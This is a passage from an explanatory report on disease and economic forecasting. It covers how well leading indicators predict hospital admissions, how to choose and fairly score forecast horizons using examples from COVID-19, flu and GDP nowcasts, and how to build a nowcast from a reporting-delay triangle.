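In California, using test-date cases, which showed the rise more clearly than report-date cases did, cut the forecast's score by almost a third. The model predicted about 11,300 test-date cases a day by 9 August, below the actual weekly average of 12,840. The forecast of admissions was still too low, but it was the closest of the three.

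In Massachusetts, the same kind of model predicted 1,559 admissions for a day when there were 198. The weekly average of cases by test date had quadrupled in three weeks, from 4,461 to 18,031, and the model extended that growth to 83,520 cases a day by the end of January. The actual figure was 4,726. The case average peaked on 8 January, only about five days before admissions peaked on 13 January, and had not yet peaked on 3 January.

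The two results have the same cause. To forecast further ahead than the lead of three or four days, the model had to forecast the cases themselves, which it did by continuing their recent growth. This worked at the start of a wave but failed badly near its peak.

The breakdown by week and horizon fits this explanation. In Massachusetts, the model with test-date cases was the most accurate in all but two of the 15 weeks from November 2021 to February 2022, but its errors in those two weeks were large enough to make it less accurate on average. In both states, the models scored about the same at horizons under two weeks, and the test-date model was clearly worse beyond three weeks. A hospital that needed forecasts for the next week and could tolerate an occasional bad one might reasonably prefer the test-date model.

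### How far to trust the result

Reich and colleagues used finalized data from 26 July 2022 and gave the models each Monday's counts on the same day, although a real forecaster would have had one to three fewer days of data. This favoured the case data, particularly cases by test date, so the finding that they did not help is more convincing.

The researchers put cases at a disadvantage as a predictor by smoothing them with an average of the past seven days while leaving admissions unsmoothed. This averaging delays the case signal by three days, and cases led admissions by only three or four. The model could recover some of the lost lead from its other lags, but not necessarily all of it.

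The test period also had some influence on the choice of models. From July 2021, Massachusetts reported no cases at weekends, and the models did badly on the resulting zeros in their first run. The researchers then added the smoothing, chose the specifications again and repeated the test. They acknowledge that this could have fitted the models to the test period, though a forecaster working at the time would probably have made the same change.

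All 56 specifications had fixed coefficients and linear relations, so the result does not rule out a gain from a more flexible model. Reich and colleagues suggest refitting on a recent window but expect such models to still struggle when a trend suddenly changes.

### Evidence that a predictor helped

Nguyen (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Hospital Census*, reached a more favourable conclusion about cases. Nguyen forecast the *hospital census* (the number of beds that COVID-19 patients occupied at midnight) in 11 hospitals around Charlotte, North Carolina, and a virtual hospital that treated patients at home. The predictor was the daily number of new infections recorded in 11 local counties. The model assumed a stable long-run relation between the two series. If infections rose far above the level that matched the current census, it predicted that the census would rise until the relation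 held again.

For forecasts made daily from 16 June to 28 November 2020 and covering the next seven days, the model had a median error of 5.9%, about 11% lower than the 6.6% of a standard time-series model that used only past census figures. In the worst 5% of cases, the model's errors were at least 13.4% and the time-series model's were at least 14.3%.

The comparison is looser than a strict test with and without the predictor, because the two models have different structures. Nguyen also chose the form of the model using data through 5 December, which included the whole scoring period. Infections had a longer lead here than in the two-state study. The correlation was highest at a lead of 14 days, although it was between 0.7 and 0.8 for all leads from 0 to 21 days.

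We should expect a longer lead over the census than over admissions, because patients stay in hospital for days or weeks and the census keeps rising after admissions have peaked. In Austin, Texas, cases led the census by eight days and admissions led it by six, according to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. The difference suggests that cases led admissions by only about two days. Admissions also correlated more strongly with the census (0.95) than cases did (0.72). Nguyen's baseline did not include admissions, so the test does not show whether infections would have improved a forecast that already used admissions.

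Sewage data improved forecasts more in Virginia than in Germany. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions for the state and its five health regions between October 2021 and December 2023. Each time they made a forecast, they refitted a model of admissions and sewage on a short recent window. Their analysis favoured windows of 10 to 16 weeks because older data made the series less predictable. Sewage data improved the forecasts mainly during surges, when including it raised the share of outcomes within the forecast ranges by 20 percentage points.

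Within each window, Adiga and colleagues also ran a *Granger causality* test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of a second series beyond what the second's own past values provide. During surges, sewage data often improved predictions of admissions in this way. At other times the relation weakened, ran in both directions or reversed, so that admissions predicted sewage. A model with one fixed lag for the whole period would have averaged over these changes.

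Some of the gain may come from the model rather than the sewage data, because the main comparison was with a standard admissions model that had a different structure. McDonald and colleagues, by contrast, found most of the gains when cases were not rising. They forecast cases rather than admissions and used claims, surveys and searches as indicators, so both findings can hold. A predictor's performance in one phase of an epidemic is poor evidence of its performance in another, so a forecaster needs to score the phase in which people will use the forecast.

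The size of the area also affects how much a predictor helps. McDonald and colleagues found less clear gains for whole states than for hospital regions, where counts are noisier and a second series helps steady the estimate. Mellor and colleagues cite work in which local testing data improved admission forecasts for small areas.

### Seven indicators in Colorado

Testing predictors one at a time does not show which of them an agency could stop collecting. In *Identifying real-time surveillance indicators*, Grover, Hill and colleagues compared seven predictors in Colorado from October 2020 to March 2024. They first used each predictor alone, then put all seven in one model and removed them one at a time. They used an archive of the state's daily files to reconstruct most of the data as officials saw them at the time.

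They analyzed the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023, separately from the months that followed. Data on past admissions as they stood at the time were available only for the first period. The table covers the other six indicators. R² is the share of the variance in admissions that a model explains. The last two columns refer to the months after the emergency.

| Indicator | Lead during the emergency | Lead afterwards | R² alone | R² of the full model without it |
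|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits for COVID-19 | 2 days | 1 day | 0.933 | 0.967 |
| Hospital census | 0 days | −7 days | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| Reported cases | 1 day | 0 days | 0.897 | 0.974 |
| Share of tests positive, statewide | 4 days | 13 days | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| Share of tests positive, selected sites | 6 days | 13 days | 0.629 | 0.975 |
| Sewage | 3 days | 0 days | 0.592 | 0.973 |

The full model had an R² of 0.975. Reported cases did well alone but added almost nothing to the other predictors, so Colorado could have stopped counting them without harming its estimates of admissions. Leaving out the positive-test shares slightly improved the model during the emergency and made no difference afterward. The 13-day leads for these shares are unreliable because 13 days was the longest shift the researchers tried.

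Sewage data was the weakest indicator when used alone after the emergency, yet removing it during the emergency raised the average error by 1.6, more than removing any other indicator except the hospital census (6.3). It contained different information from the hospital data but gave little advance notice. The researchers hid the latest four days of sewage data to allow for laboratory processing time, which left a usable lead of −1 day during the emergency and −4 days afterwards.

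These results describe nowcasts more than forecasts, since the outcome was average admissions over the seven days ending on the target date and most indicators were lagged by a few days at most. The scoring was also lenient. For the emergency, the researchers predicted each of three periods from the other two, so the models for the first period learned from later data. The figures for the months afterwards measure how well the models fit the data used to build them. They support a ranking of indicators, but not an estimate of how accurate the models would have been in use.

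### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a fast indicator that performed worse than slow official data. It used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict CDC's own figure for that share, which CDC typically publishes about two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) recounts that in February 2013 the service was estimating more than double CDC's figure.

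That article compared three ways of estimating the current week. The first column gives the average absolute error in percentage points of doctor visits, and skill is measured against the delayed CDC data.

| Method | Average error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | −56% |
| Delayed CDC data with a seasonal pattern | 0.311 | 0% |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 25% |

Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Even CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of the current week. Google's engineers had originally searched 50 million terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points, and had to discard terms about high school basketball, which is popular during flu season. With so many candidates, some will match past data by chance, and they can only be identified by testing on data from a later period. The first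 version then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) attribute the later errors at least partly to changes in Google's search algorithm and to the engineers' decision not to use previous CDC reports. Algorithm changes can alter what people search for even if the amount of flu stays the same.

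The searches were still useful, since adding them to the delayed CDC data removed a quarter of the error left by the CDC data alone. Google's error in one week predicted its error in the next, so the combined model could use the latest known errors to correct the current estimate. A health agency that had only compared Google's estimates with the delayed CDC data would have discarded the searches.

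## Choosing the horizon and scoring it fairly

The flu searches helped estimate the current week, a horizon of zero. When a predictor loses its lead, forecasters often shorten their horizon too, from two weeks ahead to one week ahead or to the present. Their errors then nearly always shrink, even if they know no more about the future than before.

### Why a shorter horizon scores better

Less can change in a shorter time. In the earlier weekly example, the variance of the change in the predictor *x* is 0.40 over one week and 0.72 over two. A closer target date may also lie within the usable lead.

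When the forecast horizon is short, part of the target period has often already passed. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) gives forecasts for "this week and the next 2 weeks". The current week ended on Saturday 28 March, so four of its seven days had begun by the forecast origin, and the estimate for that week was more a nowcast than a forecast.

A forecaster's error has to be compared with a baseline's to show whether the forecaster knows more or has only chosen an easier target. The baseline must have the same target date and use data published by the same cutoff date.

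Suppose the predictor in the weekly example has no lead. As a baseline, take the best linear prediction from the last published outcome. This is the last published value multiplied by whatever factor makes the average squared error smallest. If the target date is *m* weeks after the last published outcome, and *m* is at least 1,

baseline error variance = 1.2 − 0.8^(2*m*) ÷ 1.2

If the outcome comes out one week late, *m* is 1 for a nowcast and 3 for a forecast two weeks ahead. If the outcome comes out with no delay, *m* is one lower at each horizon.

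| Target | Model's error variance | Baseline's, outcome one week late | Skill | Baseline's, outcome out at once | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This week | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0 | None: the figure is already out |
| 1 week ahead | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Moving the target from two weeks ahead to the present cuts the model's error variance by 75%, from 0.79 to 0.20, even though the forecaster uses the same value of *x* on the same day in both cases.

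The nowcast is valuable only if the outcome is published late. Without a delay, anyone can look up the figure, which is better than a nowcast with an error variance of 0.20.

Measured skill also depends on the baseline. Most forecast evaluations use a no-change forecast, which repeats the last published value. If the outcome in the example is published without delay, the model's skill against a no-change forecast is 30% one week ahead, 29% two weeks ahead and 32% three weeks ahead. Against the best linear prediction, it is 16%, 8% and 4%. Skill against the no-change forecast stays steady because that forecast worsens quickly, even as the model's information runs out. Far enough ahead, the no-change forecast has an error variance of 2.4, twice that of the long-run average, so a forecaster who ignored all current data and always predicted the average would score 50% against it.

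### COVID-19 forecasts in the United States

In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government agencies. It combined them into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the Hub's baseline as a no-change forecast with a range based on past weekly changes.

At first the ensemble forecast cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to four weeks ahead. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), a group that included the Hub's leaders, explained why they later shortened this horizon. They assessed skill and *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast's range. A 95% range should contain 95% of outcomes. One week ahead, the ensemble's 95% ranges had coverage of 89–92% for all three measures. Four weeks ahead, coverage was still 88% for deaths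 but below 80% for cases.

During several waves, the 95% ranges for cases and hospital admissions missed the actual numbers in more than half of the states for several weeks in a row, mostly at the longer horizons. The Hub shortened its case forecasts to two weeks on 6 September 2021 and to one week by 27 September, when it also limited hospital forecasts to 14 days. It kept producing the longer forecasts for research but left them out of its official ensemble.

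The death forecasts kept a four-week horizon, and their skill rose from 33% at one week to 47% at four. This is probably because cases lead deaths by weeks, so much of the four-week horizon lay within the usable lead. But the baseline was a no-change forecast, so some of the rise may only reflect the baseline getting worse at longer horizons. The steady coverage is better evidence that the death forecasts stayed reliable.

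COVID-19 case forecasts were unreliable at the start of two waves, even one week ahead. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Scores and coverage were worse at four weeks than at one, as expected. At the state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline over all horizons. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's coverage was below 50% even one week ahead. In the last forecasts that CDC posted, at the start of the Omicron wave in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places at every horizon.

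CDC then stopped forecasting cases. Lopez and colleagues date the decision to December 2021 and attribute it to repeated periods of low coverage. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) gives the date as February 2022. *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), a notice from the US Department of Health and Human Services, still presented case forecasts on 26 January 2022, with a warning that they had recently been unreliable at all four weekly horizons. The three dates may refer to different steps in the withdrawal.

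A shorter horizon was the right way to limit the gradual loss of accuracy as forecasts reach further ahead, but it could not solve the problem of sudden surges. When cases multiply within a week, as they did in December 2021, even one week is too far ahead for a method that extends recent growth.

### Influenza forecasts and later seasons

CDC runs a similar hub for influenza, called FluSight. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report the coverage of FluSight's 95% ranges for weekly hospital admissions at each horizon. The baseline is again a no-change forecast.

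| Horizon | Ensemble, 2021–22 | Ensemble, 2022–23 | Baseline, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 89% | 86% | 79% |
| 2 weeks | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 3 weeks | 85% | 79% | 71% |
| 4 weeks | 83% | 78% | 70% |

Forecasting one week ahead instead of four raised coverage by an average of six to eight percentage points. In the worst week of 2022–23, when admissions were rising steeply, coverage was 15% four weeks ahead and 29% one week ahead, too low for a hospital to have relied on either forecast.

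The ensemble kept its advantage over the baseline in the next three seasons. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for states and territories that imply skill of 27% in 2022–23, 26% in 2023–24 and 40% in 2024–25. These figures pool the current week with the three weeks after it, so they do not show how much skill was left at the longest horizon.

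For 2024–25, Frutos and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 91% of state outcomes, but *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the ensemble's 90% ranges contained only 76%. The slightly narrower range cannot explain so large a gap. Frutos and colleagues may have found higher coverage partly because they started scoring after the first six weeks of forecasts, which left out November and December, when the season was getting under way.

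In Europe, an ensemble for 26 countries beat a no-change forecast in most countries and weeks of the 2023/24 and 2024/25 winters, although its prediction ranges were somewhat too narrow (*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, 2026). In New Zealand in 2025, errors in forecasts of up to 28 days grew with the horizon for most outcomes (*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, 2026). The New Zealand influenza ranges contained 99.6% of outcomes, so they were too wide. A range can have good coverage and still be too wide to guide a decision, so a forecaster needs to report coverage and skill together.

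Health agencies use different forecast horizons. ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, still compiles forecasts for one to four weeks. In 2023, CDC was publishing COVID-19 hospital forecasts for four weeks. By April 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) covered only the current week and the next two, although teams still submit forecasts for a third week after the current one, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. CDC gives no reason for leaving that week out, but it warns on both its COVID-19 and flu pages that the ensemble may not predict rapid changes reliably.

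### GDP nowcasts and the weight of a crisis

Economists can directly compare a nowcast and a forecast of the same quarter. In *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026) estimated US GDP growth from daily, weekly and monthly data. Their forecasts used data up to the end of the previous quarter, while their nowcasts also used data from the quarter itself. They compared an established method, MIDAS-ML, with their new method, StarTime, which determines from the data whether to use each day, week or month separately or to average them.

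The errors below are average squared errors, multiplied by 1,000. "Core data" means ten weekly and monthly series plus past GDP, and "all data" means 30 series.

| Method and data | Quarters scored | Nowcast error | Forecast error | Nowcast compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarTime, core data | All | 0.198 | 0.459 | 57% lower |
| StarTime, core data | Without 2020–21 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 26% lower |
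| StarTime, all data | All | 0.332 | 0.342 | 3% lower |
| StarTime, all data | Without 2020–21 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 22% higher |
| MIDAS-ML, core data | All | 0.365 | 0.302 | 21% higher |
| MIDAS-ML, core data | Without 2020–21 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 32% lower |

The 57% reduction in squared error in the first row is the most impressive figure, but about 98% of it came from the eight pandemic quarters of 2020 and 2021, which made up less than a third of the test period. The typical error fell by only about 34%.

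The last two rows show the same problem in reverse. MIDAS-ML nowcasts were better than its forecasts in ordinary quarters, but they did so badly in the pandemic that the forecasts were better on average overall. With so few extreme quarters, the average mostly reflects how well each method happened to do in 2020.

Even the gain in ordinary quarters is probably larger than a forecaster would get in practice. Corillon and colleagues did not use data vintages, and they assumed that figures for every month of the quarter were available when it ended. They describe the exercise as simplified.

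The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a nowcast of GDP growth every week, so its error can be tracked as the official release approaches. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, scored the nowcasts from 2002 to mid-2020, including those the bank's staff reconstructed for the years before 2016. The table shows their skill in squared errors, relative to a baseline of past average growth.

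| Weeks before the first official estimate | Expansions only | 2002–2019 | 2002 to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −72% | −17% | 5% |
| 10 | −28% | 31% | 82% |
| 0 | 2% | 55% | 69% |

In expansions, the nowcasts were less accurate than the past average until about four weeks before the release, and after that they at best matched it. All of the model's advantage came from the recession of 2007–09 and the first half of 2020. At 20 weeks before the release, the model beat the past average only when the second quarter of 2020 was included.

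The last column is also an exception to the rule that shorter horizons score better, because skill is lower in the week of the release than ten weeks before it. US GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter of 2020. The nowcasts were close to that figure 7 to 12 weeks before the release, but from the end of May they drifted towards a smaller fall.

Siliverstovs found a similar pattern in the euro area, with estimates made just after each quarter ended. From 2006 to 2019, the squared error of a model using five monthly indicators was 61% lower than the past average's. In expansions alone, it was 33% higher than the past average's. Siliverstovs recommends scoring expansions and recessions separately, because combining them makes complex models look better in normal times than they are.

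This is good advice for understanding a model, but a forecaster choosing a method cannot follow it directly, because economists identify a recession only after it has begun. Splitting results by what happened later also creates a bias. If a reviewer scores only the quarters that ended in a collapse, someone who predicts a collapse every quarter will look excellent. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues warn of this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. It is safer to split results by conditions visible at the forecast origin, such as the growth rate of cases over the previous two weeks.

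A few extreme errors can dominate the average even without a recession. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, forecast COVID-19 deaths in 81 countries from March to November 2020. Their average error was 0.4 times the number of deaths one week ahead and 2.6 times four weeks ahead, and they stopped at four weeks because errors kept growing. The four-week average was well above the typical error. In 66% of cases the error was smaller than the number of deaths, but the standard deviation was 28.3, so a few very large errors produced much of the average. Reporting the median error next to the mean at each horizon would show this.

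Scoring the logarithm of the outcome also helps, because it measures errors relative to the outcome and so gives large waves less weight. Mathis and colleagues tried this for influenza and got the same five best models in each season, which makes their ranking more convincing.

### How scores mislead about the horizon

The most common mistake is to average the scores over several horizons. In the weekly example with a one-week delay in the outcome, the model's pooled skill over the current week and the next two weeks is 38%, but its skill two weeks ahead is only 19%. If the forecaster stops publishing the two-week forecast, the pooled skill rises to 50%, even though the model is the same and its users have one fewer forecast.

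Pooling scores across horizons can also reverse a ranking. In *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies*, a model of COVID-19 cases in US counties beat the Hub's ensemble three and four weeks ahead but lost to it one and two weeks ahead, so which is better depends on how early the user has to act. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* averaged the scores of hospital admission forecasts over 14 days, so the published scores do not show how accurate the forecasts were for the last few days.

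A related problem arises when teams submit different horizons. *Recent scores* (2026), from the Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses it by also comparing models on a common set of horizons. That comparison excludes one family of models that covers too few horizons, as well as estimates for the previous week, which are backcasts and easier to get right. The dates must match too, because absolute scores are lower when there is little disease, and a model that entered only in quiet weeks would look better than it is. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* avoids this by comparing each pair of models only on the dates that both covered.

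Targets that include known data, such as seven-day totals, make a forecast look more accurate even without pooling. Suppose a hospital admits about 100 patients a day and publishes the figures daily. A forecast of the seven-day total ending in two days includes only two unknown days. If the forecast for each of those days is 20% too high, the total is too high by 40 patients out of 700, or 6%. If the target has to be the whole total, the baseline should include the five known days too.

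Smoothing the outcome has a similar effect. A seven-day average reduces purely random daily variation by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of seven, so errors fall even if the forecast of the trend is no better. Bhatia and colleagues used a three-day average for their death forecasts as a compromise, because daily counts were too noisy to compare with a smooth forecast and weekly totals would have made the errors artificially small. Scoring the quantity that people will use matters most. A ward manager planning shifts needs daily figures, while someone ordering supplies for the week can use the total.

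Another mistake is to choose the horizon after seeing the results. A forecaster who tries four horizons and keeps the best will nearly always keep the shortest, and its past score will overstate its accuracy. The Hub's leaders acknowledge that they set no criteria in advance. After looking at the plots, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish if its 95% ranges had never covered less than 50% of outcomes for more than three weeks in a row. One-week case forecasts passed this test in September 2021 but failed badly in the wave that began three months later.

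The decision was still reasonable, because the longer forecasts had failed in several separate waves, and waiting for a formal rule would have left misleading figures in public view. But the evidence that led to a rule cannot also confirm it. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues said they would want to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave before restoring the longer horizons. They had noticed that forecasts three to four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail for weeks.

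*Pathogen-Specific Temporal Coupling Between Outpatient Influenza-like Illness and Hospitalized Severe Acute Respiratory Infection Positivity in China* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing a one-week horizon, because surveillance reports are weekly, before scoring its 38 forecasts. But the researchers had no record of when the reports came out, so they assumed that each week's figures were available before the next forecast. If the reports were a week late, the real horizon would be two weeks.

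A forecaster can avoid most of these traps by writing down the horizons, target, baseline and minimum skill before scoring, and then reporting every horizon, including those that miss the minimum.

### Comparing the horizon with the time needed to act

Scores cannot determine the right horizon by themselves, because it also depends on what people will do with the forecast. CDC lists the uses of its hospital forecasts as extra staffing, the timing of planned operations and the purchase of supplies and equipment. Each takes a certain time to arrange, and a forecast supports the decision only if

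horizon ≥ time needed to act + time between the forecast origin and the decision

The managers in Östergötland needed 14 to 21 days to move staff and beds. The last target week in CDC's flu forecast of 25 March 2026 was 5 to 11 April, 11 to 17 days ahead. Even with no delay in reading the forecast or deciding, a manager who needed 14 days could have acted in time for only part of that week, and one who needed 21 days could not have acted in time for any of the period forecast.

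When a forecast does reach far enough, the forecaster still has to ask whether it is good enough for the decision. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose the hospital in the weekly example runs short of staff whenever the outcome exceeds 1.5, and the predictor is now 2. The manager needs two weeks to hire staff.

| What the manager relies on | Probability of a shortage in two weeks |
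|---|---|
| The long-run average only | 9% |
| The best forecast with no lead | 40% |
| The old model, which still assumes a two-week lead | 87% |

If hiring costs a quarter of what a shortage would cost, the manager should hire, because the 40% chance of a shortage is more than 25%. The forecast is useful here even though its skill two weeks ahead is only 8% or 19%, depending on when the outcome data are released. If hiring costs 60% of what a shortage would cost, the manager should wait, but with the old model they would hire. Such a mistake can be expensive, as in the earlier Massachusetts example, where the forecast was almost eight times too high.

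A forecast with little skill can therefore justify a cheap precaution if its probabilities are well calibrated. This is a reason not to withdraw a long-horizon forecast merely because its errors are large. The case for withdrawal is strong when the ranges are too narrow, as they were for COVID-19 cases, because users then cannot tell how cautious to be. Forecasters could widen the ranges instead, but Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues worried that well-calibrated ranges might be too wide to help anyone decide.

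### What to publish when the two do not meet

If the longest reliable horizon is shorter than the time needed to act, the forecaster should say so first, because users can't tell this from a number labeled "forecast." The HHS notice of January 2022 was unusually clear about this. It told readers not to rely on the forecasts for decisions about whether or when trends would change rapidly.

The forecaster can then publish the estimates that remain reliable, each with its forecast origin, target date, range and skill at that horizon. An estimate for the current week should be called a nowcast, even if the same model used to produce it as part of a forecast. The forecaster can keep making longer forecasts in a separate file for scoring, as the Hub did, to have evidence if the predictors regain their lead.

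For dates beyond that, one of several partial substitutes is to forecast the direction of change instead of its size. In 2022–23, FluSight added an experimental target for the probability that admissions would rise or fall, because ensembles tend to predict too little when admissions are rising steeply and too much when they are falling. Bhatia and colleagues offer some support for this approach. When their forecasts up to four weeks ahead put a country in the wrong phase of the epidemic, only 15% of those errors were in the opposite direction. But many of the others put the country in a phase labelled "likely stable" or "indeterminate", which would not have helped a manager much.

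Another substitute is to forecast a measure that changes earlier than hospital admissions. In February 2026, CDC added the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19 to its forecasts, and it says that admissions follow these visits by one to two weeks. A lead that long would help hospitals, but it needs checking, because the national study of 2022–23 described earlier measured four days and the Colorado study one to two days. With a lead of two days, a forecast of emergency visits would give a hospital little more information than a forecast of admissions.

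Scenarios can cover months, but they are better suited to planning for a bad winter than to deciding how many nurses to call in on a given date.

The remaining option is to shorten the time needed to act. A hospital that agrees in advance on which staff it can call in and which operations it can postpone at a day's notice needs a horizon of one or two days instead of 14. A nowcast of admissions that won't appear in official figures until next week is early enough to be useful to that hospital.

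## Building a nowcast from incomplete reports

An analyst can make such a nowcast by starting from the admissions already on record and estimating how many are still missing. The method works for any event with two dates, the day it happened and the day it was recorded. Insurers call it the chain ladder. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted it for health agencies in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, and the example below follows the same logic.

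### The reporting triangle

The analyst puts the counts in a table with one row for each event date and one column for each delay. Rows for old dates are full, but the newest row has a count only in the first column because its later reports have not arrived. The empty cells form a triangle in the bottom right corner, and the nowcast estimates the counts that belong there.

The analyst first has to decide how long to wait before treating a row as complete. Reporting delays range from days for influenza to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*, a 2025 toolbox for correcting them. For COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals between April and July 2020, 14 days was enough to capture over 95% of the deaths reported within four weeks, as Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020) found in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*.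 A cutoff that is too short leaves late reports out of the estimate, while a needlessly long one leaves fewer complete rows to learn from.

Suppose that hospitals report every death within three days and that today is day 6.

| Day of death | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 28 | 21 | 9 | 100 |
| 2 | 38 | 32 | 19 | 11 | 100 |
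| 3 | 48 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| 4 | 54 | 44 | 28 | | 126 |
| 5 | 66 | 46 | | | 112 |
| 6 | 72 | | | | 72 |

The last column suggests that deaths peaked on day 4. To correct it, the analyst measures how much the counts usually grow with each day of waiting, using only the rows that have both figures:

- From the same day to one day later, the total for days 1–5 grew from 248 to 434, a factor of 1.75.
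- From one day to two days later, the total for days 1–4 grew from 322 to 414, a factor of 1.286.
- From two days to three days later, the total for days 1–3 grew from 288 to 320, a factor of 1.111.

The count is complete after three days. Working backwards from 100% gives reported shares of 1 ÷ 1.111 = 90% after two days, 90% ÷ 1.286 = 70% after one day and 70% ÷ 1.75 = 40% on the same day. These shares are the estimated cumulative delay distribution. Dividing each partial count by its share gives the estimated final count.

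| Day of death | Reported so far | Share expected by now | Estimated final count | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 126 | 90% | 140 | 14 |
| 5 | 112 | 70% | 160 | 48 |
| 6 | 72 | 40% | 180 | 108 |

Deaths have risen by 20 a day since day 2 and have not peaked. The division fails when a partial count is zero, because the estimate is then zero too, even if the analyst expects few reports by that time. Johnson and colleagues add a correction for this case.

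### Adding a range

Even if the shares are exactly right, chance affects how many reports arrive early. If each death independently has a 40% chance of entering the records the same day, the standard deviation of the estimate for day 6 is

√(72 × 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 16

The final count is therefore probably between about 148 and 212. For day 4, where only a tenth of the reports are missing, the same calculation gives 132 to 148.

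In practice, ranges have to be wider, because hospitals send reports in batches and the shares vary from day to day. If the same-day share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the 72 deaths could mean a final count of 144 to 240. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because an error in the share changes the estimate more when the share is small.

Johnson and colleagues measure this extra uncertainty from the method's past errors. For each of a series of past days, they hide all reports that arrived later, make the nowcast, and compare the predicted number of missing events with the number eventually reported. They do this separately for each horizon, since today's figure is harder to estimate than last week's. They use the errors to set the spread of a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. They then draw the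 number of missing events from this distribution and add it to the number already reported, so the range never falls below the known count.

By default, the method uses data covering three times the maximum delay, half to estimate the delays and half to measure the errors. With a 14-day maximum delay, that is six weeks, which an agency may not have at the start of an outbreak.

### When reporting speeds up

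The calculation depends on stable reporting delays, but delays in England changed quickly in April 2020. Stoner and colleagues estimate that the share of deaths reported within two days rose from about 50% on 8 April to about 70% on 22 April in five of the seven regions. In the other two, the South West and the North East and Yorkshire, reporting was fast throughout.

An outdated share produces an error that is easy to calculate:

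nowcast = true count × (current share ÷ assumed share)

If 100 people have died and reporting has sped up so that 70% of deaths are on record, up from 50%, an analyst who still assumes 50% divides 70 by 0.5 and gets a nowcast of 140. If reporting instead slows from 70% to 50% and the analyst still assumes 70%, the nowcast is 50 divided by 0.7, or about 71.

A gradual change in the share also distorts the trend. If deaths had stayed at 100 a day during that fortnight, the nowcast would have risen from 100 to 140, and the epidemic would have appeared to be growing. If deaths had fallen from 100 to 71 a day, the nowcast would have stayed at about 100. English hospital deaths were falling at the time, so an outdated share would have hidden some of the improvement.

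### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to estimate the delays over a moving window, as analysts do to track a changing lead. Suppose the share was 50% until 8 April and then rose steadily to 70% by 22 April. The table shows the nowcast on 22 April, when 70 of 100 deaths have been reported. It ignores the short wait before the latest shares are known.

| Data used to estimate the share | Average share | Nowcast |
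|---|---|---|
| Only days before 8 April | 50% | 140 |
| Last 28 days | 55% | 127 |
| Last 14 days | 60% | 117 |
| Last 7 days | 65% | 108 |

A shorter window reduces the error but does not remove it, because the average reflects the middle of the window rather than its end. A shorter window also makes the estimate noisier. If the share varies at random by about 10 percentage points from day to day, a 28-day average is typically off by about 2 points and a seven-day average by about 4.

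The second remedy is to let the delays change over time within the model. Stoner and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the reporting share in each region and add a weekly cycle because hospitals have fewer administrative staff at weekends. The model can then follow a trend in reporting speed instead of averaging over it. But it needs more computing time and enough recent data to distinguish a real change from noise. Their model took 10 to 20 minutes to run on the English deaths and about 12 hours on 230 weeks of respiratory infections in 22 Brazilian health regions.

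The third remedy, allowing for *overdispersion*, uses a distribution in which counts can vary more than in a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This gives a wider range that better reflects the uncertainty, but it does not correct a nowcast that is too high or too low on average.

Stoner and colleagues compared five models on the English deaths. On each of the 20 days from 15 April to 4 May 2020, they nowcast that day's deaths using only the reports available by then. The figures are deaths per region per day.

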